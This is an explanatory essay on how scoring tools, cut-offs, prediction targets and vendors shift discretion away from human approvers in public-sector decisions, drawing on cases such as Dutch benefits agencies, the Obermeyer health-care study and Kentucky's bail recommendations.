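# Proxy Control and Discretion in Automated Decision Systems with Human Approval

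## Human approval, discretion and proxy control: the basic terms

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which visa applications need a closer look and whether a suspect should face charges. Often the software produces only a score or a recommendation, and an official, called the approver, must accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

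Proxy control means steering the outcomes of individual cases by shaping the tool whose outputs others approve, without deciding the cases oneself. Before a case reaches the approver, other people have already chosen what the tool predicts, how high a score has to be, and which recommendations can appear on the screen. The term is descriptive and does not name a settled legal doctrine. Related legal disputes are about older questions, such as who may exercise a statutory power and what counts as making a rule.

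Proxy control also differs from a proxy variable, which is a measurable stand-in for something else. A person exercises proxy control, sometimes by choosing the variable. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) repeats an example of a proxy variable from the EU's fundamental rights agency. A public body checking its own algorithms found more errors in tax declarations from people with recently issued national identification numbers. Those people were almost always immigrants, so a few digits of the number could reveal immigrant status.

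### Approval before the decision and review after it

In full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a social security system that works out whether a person qualifies for a benefit and how much to pay. Under recommendation with approval, an official decides after seeing the output. Under human review after the fact, the decision binds the claimant before a person looks at it.

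How British data protection law treats a decision depends on whether it had "meaningful human involvement". In its draft guidance, the ICO expects the approver to have authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and weigh the relevant data. The approver must act before the organisation applies the decision, and must do so in every case, because spot checks leave some decisions without human involvement. The ICO uses "human intervention" to mean later review, which the affected person must invoke as a right and which must be done by someone able to change the result (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). Prior approval may catch a mistake before it reaches a claimant, whereas later review happens only after the agency has refused her, and only if she knows she can ask for it.

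A signature doesn't settle which arrangement an agency has. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if approvers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the process becomes in effect automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. When approvers rely on a tool that heavily, the EDPS wants agencies to presume the process is automated and design their oversight accordingly.

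### One claim, from the rule to the revised tool

A hypothetical agency pays a hardship supplement to tenants. It receives 10,000 claims a year and employs twenty caseworkers, who each handle 500. One claimant, Ms Doyle, is two months behind with her rent.

Under the legislature's rule, the agency may pay the supplement to a tenant whose home is at serious risk. An amendment to the rule would apply to all 10,000 claims. The current wording leaves someone to judge what counts as serious risk, and the word "may" leaves someone to choose whether to pay even when the risk is serious. This is discretion, the room a legal rule leaves an official to choose among lawful outcomes. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), from Australia's federal complaints body, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, lists "may" among the typical signs of discretion, along with broad standards such as "fit and proper person".

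A rule can leave officials to judge whether a legal condition holds and to choose the consequence. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, gives the example of a health authority that finds bad fruit in a shop. The authority judges whether the fruit is rotten, which is the legal condition, and then chooses whether to close the shop, fine the owner or publish the finding in the local newspaper. Covilla notes that German law widely accepts discretion over consequences but confines judgement about conditions to specific cases, so lawyers differ on what counts as discretion. A scoring tool can affect both decisions, because a prediction can stand in for the condition and a menu of recommendations can narrow the choice of consequences.

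The agency's technical team decides which records the tool reads, such as arrears, past claims and court filings. No database shows that Ms Doyle's brother paid part of her last rent and wants the money back. A clerk who mistypes her arrears may change the outcome of one claim, while whoever words the claim form or leaves court filings out of the inputs may change the outcome of any claim in which the missing fact would have counted. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns agencies that questions, fields and labels can favour one type of response over another.

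Nobody can measure "serious risk" on the day of a claim, so the team builds the tool to predict a target, a recorded quantity that stands in for the legal criterion. Here the target is whether the landlord files for eviction within six months. This choice affects how the tool scores all 10,000 claims. If the team had chosen a move to a homeless shelter instead, tenants who leave before any court filing might score higher, and tenants with relatives to take them in might score lower.

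The tool then turns Ms Doyle's records into a score of 57 out of 100, without anyone making a choice about her at this step. The relevant choices came earlier and concerned the data, the target and the weight the model gives to each item. If a technician edits one weight by hand, the score changes for every claimant with that item on file.

A manager has set the cut-off, the score at which the recommendation changes, at 60. In a typical year, 800 claims score between 55 and 59, so lowering the cut-off to 55 would reverse the recommendation for all of them, including Ms Doyle's.

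Her caseworker, Mr Pratt, sees the word "refuse". The designers also decided what else the system could have shown him, and the only alternative is "pay". Paying for three months and then looking at the case again might be lawful, but no caseworker sees that option because the designers didn't include it.

Mr Pratt can accept the recommendation or override it. If he overrides it, Ms Doyle gets her money and no other claimant's outcome changes. He makes that choice separately for each of 500 claims a year.

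If he accepts, she can appeal. A reviewer who reverses the refusal also changes one outcome, though a court ruling against the tool itself could affect everyone the tool scores. Appeals can also have a wider effect when organisations track the results of human reviews, as the ICO tells them to, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

Finally, the agency revises the tool by tuning or retraining it. Tuning means changing weights, cut-offs, instructions or output options by hand. Retraining means refitting the model on new data, which may include approvers' past decisions. Someone who tunes a cut-off picks the new value and can usually say which way the recommendations will move, whereas someone who retrains the model picks the data and the timing, and the fitting procedure sets the new weights. Either change can affect every later claim. Mitrou and colleagues point out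 that a system that keeps learning may treat similar cases differently at different times, so a tenant with Ms Doyle's exact record might score 61 in January. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to keep old versions of their rules usable, so that a backdated claim can be assessed under the version that applied at the time.

Mr Pratt can soften the rule for Ms Doyle in an afternoon. But an agency can soften a rule in code only by redesigning the system, as Dedyaev (2026) stresses in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*. The starkest of Dedyaev's six cases is MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Michigan switched it on with a single administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Changing a cut-off is technically quick, so most of that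 delay must have been institutional. Dedyaev argues that such reversals generally happen only when a court, a legislature or a public scandal forces them.

### Who signs, and whose choice makes the difference

Economists have terms for the difference between Mr Pratt's position and the manager's. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who holds the information. Aghion and Tirole examine overload and urgency, among other conditions, as sources of a subordinate's real authority, since a busy superior signs what the subordinate puts forward. Their theory concerns people in organisations, but it extends readily to software. A caseworker with 500 files is in the busy superior's position, and the people who shaped the tool supply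 the information. Scholars of public administration have long argued that computerisation moves discretion towards designers in this way.

The person with formal authority over a decision may have little to do with the case. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, has a note for agencies that want a bill to authorise automated decisions. Under that note, *Automated decision making* (2026), the bill must nominate a natural person, by position or title, as having ultimate responsibility. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests the Secretary of the department, who is unlikely ever to open Ms Doyle's file. A court can learn from the nomination whom to hold responsible, but not whose choice produced the refusal.

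In Canada's system for sorting visitor-visa applications, by contrast, officers see the files but not the sorting rules. They formally keep their discretion, but *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of government documents on the system, found that they are not told the triage rules or given the system's analysis. The study treats this as insulating their judgement from the algorithm. Officers therefore cannot rely on the system's analysis, but they also cannot correct for its sorting rules. The government's impact assessment gives little detail on how the sorting affects what happens to an application.

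A simple test finds the influence behind the signature. Hold everything else fixed, vary one person's choice, and count the outcomes that change. In symbols, let D_i(c, z) be the final decision in case i when the person chooses c and everything else is z. The influence of switching from c to c′ is the number of cases for which

D_i(c, z) ≠ D_i(c′, z).

"Everything else" has to include how each caseworker would respond to either recommendation. If it included their actual decisions, the cut-off would have no influence by definition.

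The test can be applied to a manager who lowers the cut-off from 60 to 55, which changes the recommendation from "refuse" to "pay" in 800 claims. If the caseworkers would have paid 60 of these and refused another 100 whatever the screen showed, the manager's one choice changes the outcome of the remaining 640, while Mr Pratt's choice about Ms Doyle changes one outcome.

The same figures show why the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation, is a poor measure of influence. Under the old cut-off, the tool recommended refusing 800 claims and the caseworkers refused 740 of them, an agreement rate of 92.5 per cent. But they would have refused 100 of those 740 anyway. An approver who agreed with every recommendation might be deferring completely, or might be judging independently and reaching the same results. Agreement does not measure accuracy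 either, since the tool and the approver can both be wrong about the same tenant.

The count depends on the alternative used for comparison. Mr Pratt could in principle reverse all 500 of his recommendations, so his influence looks enormous when he is compared with an imaginary colleague who does so. A comparison with the caseworker at the next desk, who might have decided 30 of his claims differently, is more informative about how the agency works. The manager's influence is also conditional, because moving the cut-off would change nothing if all twenty caseworkers ignored the screen. The test counts changed decisions, but it does not show whether the 640 changes were lawful or how much each one mattered to the tenant.

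The ICO's draft guidance does not count designing a system as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before any real decision and so "cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome". That makes sense as protection for Ms Doyle, who needs somebody able to look at her own facts. But it is wrong as a description of influence, because the manager's choice alters 640 specific outcomes, even though the manager doesn't know whose. The ICO comes close to conceding this in the same guidance. When a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and software applies the rule, the ICO treats the decision as the human's. A cut-off of 60 is also a rule that a human set in advance, although it applies to a score that evaluates the tenant, whereas the card rule involves no evaluation of the customer.

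### Why steering is not wrong in itself

Elected leaders and managers are supposed to steer officials. If twenty caseworkers each apply their own idea of serious risk, Ms Doyle's supplement depends on who opens her file. Mitrou and colleagues accept that discretion can lead to this kind of unequal treatment, and a common cut-off is one way to reduce it. Steering also has a democratic justification. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats public agencies as agents of the public, exercising delegated authority on its behalf and within mandates set by law. On that view, a caseworker who ignored every instruction from above would be harder to defend.

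So the questions about any piece of proxy control are who steers, by what authority and how visibly. Suppose last year's cut-off was 55 and someone raised it to 60. The minister might have done it under a statutory power, to stay within the budget, and published the change. Or an analyst at the software contractor might have done it after an unrecorded phone call from the finance office. The test of influence gives 640 either way, and the refusal letters would look identical, because the public typically sees an agency's outputs and not the judgements behind them, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues.

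The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to design their systems so that outsiders can establish who made a decision, how, and under what authority. It also advises them to consider whether the audit trail records changes to how the system operates. The second piece of advice matters more for Ms Doyle, because a record that begins when Mr Pratt opens her file will show that he refused her claim on a recommendation and had the authority to do so, but not who raised the cut-off.

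## Who gains discretion when software scores the cases

The argument that software takes discretion away from people like Mr Pratt builds on an older observation about how much they used to decide. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have a lot of freedom in handing out benefits or penalties. They have more cases than time, and their rules are too vague to settle every case, so they work out routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this view, twenty caseworkers applying a legislature's hardship rule are making part of the policy themselves.

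Computers made that less true in some agencies. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced the change in how the Dutch state handled student grants and traffic fines.

### From street level to system level

Officials at the old student grants office knew many of their applicants and had enormous leeway. They gave women smaller grants than men because they reasoned that a woman could sew her own clothes. When a student arrived by car, the head of the department would decide that anyone who could afford a car could also pay for an education.

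The ministry began to computerise this work in the mid-1960s, at first mainly to store records and print letters. But each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. A template for decision letters needs a fixed list of possible decisions and a standard way of choosing among them. Once the assessment is standard, officials also know exactly which facts to ask for. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A statute of 1986 then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later the students entered the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear as well.

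Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, so a police officer could let a driver off with a warning and a prosecutor could lower the fine. A new law moved traffic offences into administrative law, cameras largely replaced patrol cars, and a computer at a central collection agency issued fines at fixed rates. A driver who could prove that a road sign was missing might once have persuaded a prosecutor to reduce the fine, but the new law doesn't allow that.

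Bovens and Zouridis sort agencies of this kind into three types:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main use of computers | Recording data | Assessing cases | Running the whole process |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None for the agency |

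A system-level bureaucracy is an agency in which software designers, not front-line staff, make the choices that settle most cases. Ms Doyle's agency is at the screen level, because Mr Pratt still has to approve each result. Bovens and Zouridis have a fairly low opinion of that arrangement. They cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that officials made most of their errors when an expert system gave them incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level agency may rank last of their three types from a constitutional point of view.

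They see a different constitutional problem at the system level, where designers end up writing rules because a program can't run until someone decides what each vague term in the statute means. The designers of the student grants system, for instance, had to turn the provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected their reading of the law.

The usual controls are poorly suited to the designers' power, because a superior's signature, an objection and an appeal all concern the decision in a single case, and designers don't decide single cases. An appeal did catch the error over travel expenses, but a court rules only on what somebody contests. Bovens and Zouridis therefore treat the designers' power mainly as a problem of political accountability, and argue that parliament must be able to check the translation of its statutes into code. They propose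 reviewing the software before new rules take effect, publishing the decision trees online, and adding hardship clauses for people whose circumstances the program can't account for. In the two Dutch cases, politicians had approved the legal amendments and the computer budgets, but nobody had explicitly debated whether the whole change was desirable.

### Programmers and data analysts

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updated this account with newer Dutch cases. By 2014 a computer alone decided 77 per cent of child benefit applications, and computers also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The update describes software developers and data analysts as specialists with considerable freedom.

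At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of developers proposes new applications and links between systems. Management must approve each proposal, so the team has no formal power to decide. But the developers work out which data to use, which databases to connect and which gaps in the legislation need repair, so managers choose among options the developers have framed.

Old code limits what programmers can do. The child benefit and tax systems had been added to over many years, and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process, which made it hard for programmers to change a rule deliberately.

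Data analysts look for patterns across all the cases. At the Dutch tax authority, they help to identify returns that deserve a closer check and low-risk taxpayers whose returns can go through quickly, so they influence which cases a human sees at all. Officials who assess small and medium-sized businesses still have discretion, but an algorithm selects which returns they see. If Ms Doyle's agency adopted the same design, Mr Pratt might be completely free to decide the claims he received but have no say in which ones those were.

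Analysts also need a manager's approval before the agency acts on their findings, and privacy law can restrict their data. Dutch agencies looking for benefit fraud, for example, could not directly merge their files with those of water companies or car rental firms. A national information agency had to link the encrypted files and pass any suspicious matches to the ministry. The ministry then assessed the matches before the agency that requested the analysis could investigate. Apart from such examples, Zouridis and colleagues found that regulation of analysts had barely begun.

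### Managers, agency heads and ministers

Middle managers lose control over the content of decisions, though they may gain another kind of control. In the old grants office, line managers signed off on decisions and so had some control over their content. In a system-level agency, according to Zouridis and colleagues, managers check only how much is produced, while detailed regulations and code determine the content.

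A predictive score gives managers discretion because it needs a cut-off, which they can move. They have no such setting to adjust in the Dutch systems, which apply formulas to recorded facts. Managers can also have the scoring tool edited when officials keep disagreeing with it, as US immigration authorities did with a tool for detention decisions. The law, the budget, the managers' superiors and caseworkers who ignore the score all limit this power. Publicity may not limit it much, because tenants may never hear that the cut-off has moved if the agency treats it as an internal management instrument, like a work instruction.

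Agency heads and ministers lose no formal authority, because developers and analysts work under them just as caseworkers did. Automation may even give them more power. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, use the term "artificial discretion" for cases in which artificial intelligence augments or automates administrative discretion. They count any task that requires nontrivial decisions as discretion, which is broader than the legal sense. Their examples include software that reads the amounts on handwritten cheques, which involves no choice among lawful outcomes.

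Young and colleagues recommend full automation where a task needs little discretion, and software as an aid to human judgement where data are scarce or good outcomes are hard to define. They expect more consistent decisions, lower costs and fewer opportunities for corruption. They also point out that automation gives elected officials more control by removing the bureaucrats who would otherwise carry out their decisions. A minister who wants fewer hardship payments, for example, would no longer have to persuade twenty caseworkers. But they warn that governments are tempted into overambitious projects because software is so easy to extend to more cases, and can end up with needlessly complex systems.

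The term "artificial discretion" describes who or what performs a task, and it can obscure who controls how the task is done. A minister's control depends on whether she understands what she approves. Zouridis and colleagues cite a Dutch parliamentary enquiry as evidence that politicians had quite limited control over IT and its specialists. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a minister has formal authority, as Mr Pratt does, while the specialists have much of the real authority. She can still give a crude order, such as to cut total spending, and leave the specialists to find a setting that achieves it.

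### Vendors

Many agencies buy their tools, so some of the designers work for private companies. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) starts with a case about COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to predict whether an offender would commit further crimes. Loomis, a defendant, challenged its use and lost in the state's supreme court. In 2017 the US Solicitor General advised the US Supreme Court not to take the case. The Solicitor General conceded that using gender in such predictions raised a serious constitutional question, but argued that this was a poor case for settling it because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender".

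Wisconsin said the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about that choice, and conclude that the state left it to the vendor. Wisconsin does not seem unusual. Mulligan and Bamberger cite an open-records study by Brauneis and Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. In most instances, the documents indicated that the agencies themselves didn't have access to the algorithm.

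A vendor can choose what the system optimises, which target it predicts, what kind of model it uses, which data train the model and how officials interact with the results. It can also choose which kind of error the system should avoid more. If a hardship tool is set to rarely approve payments to tenants who would have managed anyway, it will refuse more tenants who then lose their homes. A vendor's engineer may make this trade-off without anyone at the agency knowing that it exists.

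Procurement law does little to make these choices public. Mulligan and Bamberger explain that it protects values such as price, competition and fairness between bidders, and that usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. US agencies also don't have to consult the public on contracts as they do on many regulations. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes AI proposals that may bypass the conventional bidding process, which may leave local governments with even less control.

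The buyer can still limit the vendor by writing the target, the error rates or a right of inspection into the contract, if someone at the agency knows to ask. Courts sometimes limit how the agency uses the product. After teachers in Houston sued over software that scored their performance, the school district agreed in a 2017 settlement to stop dismissing teachers primarily because of their scores. The settlement did not give the district any control over how the software calculated those scores.

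Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat buying such a system as policymaking, with reasons, expert advice and public participation. They don't propose this for every technology purchase, as The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes. They also recommend "contestable design", software that exposes its value-laden settings and lets people revise them during use. This would move some discretion from the vendor back to the agency, but whether Mr Pratt or only his manager gained it would depend on who had permission to change the settings.

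### The federal government as a buyer

A large buyer can put pressure on the vendor in turn. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only those large language models (AI systems that generate text in response to prompts) whose developers follow two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

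New contracts must include these principles. A vendor that breaches them, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period and loses the contract must also pay to remove the model. But the order directs officials to give vendors latitude in how they comply, and to let them meet the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers).

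The White House budget office (OMB) issued the detailed guidance that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It requires agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints about biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign regulator. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

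The guidance is milder in tone than the order and drops the reference to DEI from the neutrality principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares the guidance to the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Much of the argument in 2026 was about a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency. The March draft would have let the government assess a system and suspend its use until it was satisfied with the repairs (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). Companies objected, and GSA published a substantially revised draft in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft,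 Nvidia and other companies still had major complaints in August, some about the neutrality principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

GSA then issued its AI purchasing terms ahead of formal rulemaking, with some changes in response to public comments (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave the effective date as 19 October. Regardless of GSA's terms, the executive order requires neutrality terms in every new federal contract for a language model.

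If an agency used a language model to summarise claims or draft recommendations, these terms would let the White House press the vendor to change the tool without intervening in individual cases, though the vendor would still decide how to respond. When the user is a caseworker, the exception for judgements that the user can see protects Mr Pratt better than Ms Doyle, because it may allow a slanted instruction that he can easily read but she never sees. A conventional risk score like Ms Doyle's does not come from a language model, so the guidance would cover it only if the agency chose to apply it.

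### Caseworkers who work around the software

Front-line workers can keep some discretion when software processes their cases. In research on Ontario's welfare offices, the legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that caseworkers learned to enter data so that the software gave the result they wanted.

Mr Pratt could do something similar. Suppose he records the money Ms Doyle owes her brother as another month of rent arrears, and her score rises from 57 to 61. The screen now shows "pay", and he accepts the recommendation. The agency counts this as agreement, although Mr Pratt decided the outcome himself. An override would have left a record and perhaps required an explanation. A high agreement rate can therefore hide the kind of discretion the software was supposed to remove.

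Caseworkers have limited power to influence a score through the data they enter. They can do so only one claim at a time, and only if they have learned how the inputs affect the score. A technician who changes the weights can suddenly make that knowledge useless. Entering a debt to a relative as rent may also simply be falsification.

Zouridis and colleagues accept that some discretion survives in this form, because front-line officials in complicated areas of law can still manipulate the information they feed into the system. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who studied two Dutch cases and concluded that software had concealed discretion instead of shifting it. Reports and written instructions had replaced personal contact between front-line staff and the organisation's lawyers, policymakers and managers. Front-line staff still interpreted the rules, but their superiors had fewer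 chances to notice.

Data professionals may not simply inherit the discretion that caseworkers lose. *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology* (Luo, 2024), a master's thesis that systematically reviews the research, argues that their role depends on the organisation that employs them. Luo finds that new technologies can create new forms of discretion, and that the shift of discretion from street level to system level remains largely theoretical, with limited empirical support. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), a mainly conceptual study of city government, likewise argues that AI does not simply restrict discretion.

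Luo's criticism is fair as a warning against generalising. The best-documented cases are a few Dutch agencies that process huge numbers of similar files, and Bovens and Zouridis did not extend their claim to teaching, nursing or policing. But the evidence about the Dutch agencies is hard to dismiss, because caseworkers can't exercise much discretion over applications they never see.

### When discretion moves, shrinks or survives

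Discretion moves when the law leaves a term open to interpretation and someone must define it in advance for the software. If twenty caseworkers used to judge "serious risk" claim by claim, the choice of a target and a cut-off now settles much of that question for all 10,000 claims. Bovens and Zouridis expect automation to go furthest in large, centralised agencies where lawyers and system designers work together with support from efficiency-minded managers. Who gains the discretion depends on how the work is organised. If the agency buys a finished product with a fixed cut-off, the vendor gains it. If the cut-off is adjustable, the discretion goes to a manager, or to a minister who knows enough to instruct the manager.

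Discretion shrinks when the legislature rewrites the law so that nobody has a choice, as happened with Dutch speeding fines. A statute in the form "if this, then that" is easy to program, and Zouridis and colleagues note that governments sometimes adapt the law to suit the software. Designers gain little discretion from such a statute because it leaves them little to interpret. If the legislature replaced "serious risk" with two months of arrears and "may pay" with "must pay", Ms Doyle would get her supplement, and so would a tenant with the same arrears and wealthy parents. Neither Mr Pratt nor the technical team could lawfully change either outcome.

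A person entering data keeps some discretion when they have to describe facts that no database holds and know how the description will affect the result. The Dutch child benefit system leaves almost no room for this. The municipality registers a birth, the record passes automatically to the benefits agency, and in a standard case the parents only check a prefilled form. A civil servant takes over when a child is born abroad and the data are missing. Mr Pratt can shape how Ms Doyle's debt to her brother appears in the system because he types it in himself, but he could not alter an eviction filing that came directly from the court. An agency that wants to stop caseworkers from shaping entries this way will probably connect more databases, and for each connection a developer will have to decide what counts as arrears.

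## Choosing the target, the cut-offs and the available recommendations

### What the tool predicts

Even if Mr Pratt typed in every fact about Ms Doyle himself, he would have no say in what the tool uses those facts to predict. The best-known evidence on how much the choice of target matters comes from American health care.

US health systems buy commercial software to find patients with complex needs, whom they then offer extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used example. The extra help was for seriously ill patients, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer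 and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A test of the software's accuracy could easily miss this problem. Software that predicts cost can pass a test against actual costs and still be a poor guide to illness.

Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the researchers also tried a target that was not based on predicted future cost alone, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. That figure indicates how much a new target could reduce bias, but not how many health systems adopted one.

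Tax audits raise a similar problem. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the algorithm that helps the US tax authority, the IRS, choose which returns to audit has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported. It could instead predict how much tax is missing. Suppose a waiter has a 60 per cent chance of having underpaid by $500, and a surgeon has a 30 per cent chance of having underpaid by $40,000. The waiter ranks first by chance of misreporting, but the surgeon ranks first by expected underpayment, with $12,000 against $300. In the paper's comparison of models, switching from predicting whether taxpayers misreported to predicting the amount moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes. The comparison does not show that the IRS made this switch.

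An agency may also audit poorer people because it wants many audits for its money, whichever target it adopts. The IRS conducts most audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, by post, and these cost it relatively little.

An approver usually can't work out from a score what the tool was built to predict. Mr Pratt sees 57 whether the target is an eviction filing or a move to a shelter. If he learns which it is from the agency's documentation, he can sometimes correct for it, for example when he knows that a landlord tends to threaten tenants rather than take them to court. A nurse can do the same for a patient who is plainly sicker than the score suggests, but not for a patient the software never flags to her. If the agency later refits the tool on approvers' past decisions, those decisions can become the new target.

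### Where the cut-off falls

The target affects how the tool ranks people, and the cut-off affects how many of them get a given recommendation. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the cut-off's effect depends on whether the supply is fixed. When a city has a set number of homes for homeless people, a tool can change only who gets them. Judges have no set number of people to release, so a recommendation can also change the total.

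Suppose a tool scores 1,000 arrested people in whole points. It recommends release for everyone in the low-risk band, which runs up to 4, and detention for everyone else. Two hundred people score 4. A manager then lowers the top of the band to 3, and the recommendation for those 200 changes from release to detention, although nothing about them has changed. If approvers override the new recommendation in 10 per cent of these cases, they release 20 people and detain 180.

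All 180 outcomes count as changed only if the approvers would have released everyone with a 4 under the old band. As with the 800 hardship claims, the count excludes people whom the approvers would treat the same way whatever the tool recommended. If the approvers would have detained 20 of the 180 regardless, only 160 outcomes changed.

The agreement rate would barely change. If approvers followed the tool in every case before, and now follow it in all the other cases, agreement falls from 100 to 98 per cent, while 18 per cent of the 1,000 people get a different outcome.

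Kentucky made a much larger choice of this kind for its bail judges. To predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, its pretrial agency scored them from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly for criminal history. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14 points. That was 90 per cent of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 would have matched what the judges were already doing. A cut-off of 2 would have been harsher than their existing practice. The predictions would have been the same with any of these cut-offs, so the choice of 14 was a policy about how many people should have to pay for their release.

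In Kentucky, a pretrial officer telephoned judges and could tell them that a defendant was "low", "moderate" or "high" risk, but the judges didn't see the points. Defendants with 6 and 13 points were both "moderate". If the agency had moved the start of the high band from 14 to 12, judges would have heard "high" instead of "moderate" for defendants with 12 or 13 points, and they wouldn't have learned why from the call. The legislature at least put its recommendation in a public statute. An agency can also move a cut-off internally, which matters for the US immigration detention tool.

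### Which recommendations can appear

To turn a score of 13 into advice for a judge, somebody has to write a decision table that matches each level of risk to a recommendation. Two counties could use the same tool but write different tables. For a moderate score, one might recommend release with a text-message reminder of the court date, while the other might recommend an ankle monitor.

Kentucky changed its table but kept the same scoring method. The last column shows what judges would have received if the state had set the cut-off to match their existing practice.

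| Points | Level | Before June 2011 | From June 2011 | Matched to existing practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | Low | No recommendation | No money bail | No money bail |
| 4–5 | Low | No recommendation | No money bail | No recommendation |
| 6–13 | Moderate | No recommendation | No money bail | No recommendation |
| 14–24 | High | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation |

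Albright used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, so if a recommendation mattered only because it revealed the prediction, the new one should not have affected their decisions.

The law's recommendation had a large effect. Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent.

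Part of that increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the cut-off. She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge should be able to see without a tool that such defendants are low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

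Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. In her model, a judge prefers release without money bail when

p_m × c_m < p_d × c_d.

Let p_m be the chance that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, and c_m the resulting harm to the judge's reputation. Let p_d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and c_d the judge's loss from jailing them. If p_m is 0.2, c_m is 10, p_d is 0.5 and c_d is 3, the judge's expected loss is 2 from release and 1.5 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say afterwards that the law recommended release, c_m might fall to 7. The expected loss from release would then be 1.4, so the judge would choose release without having learned anything new about the defendant.

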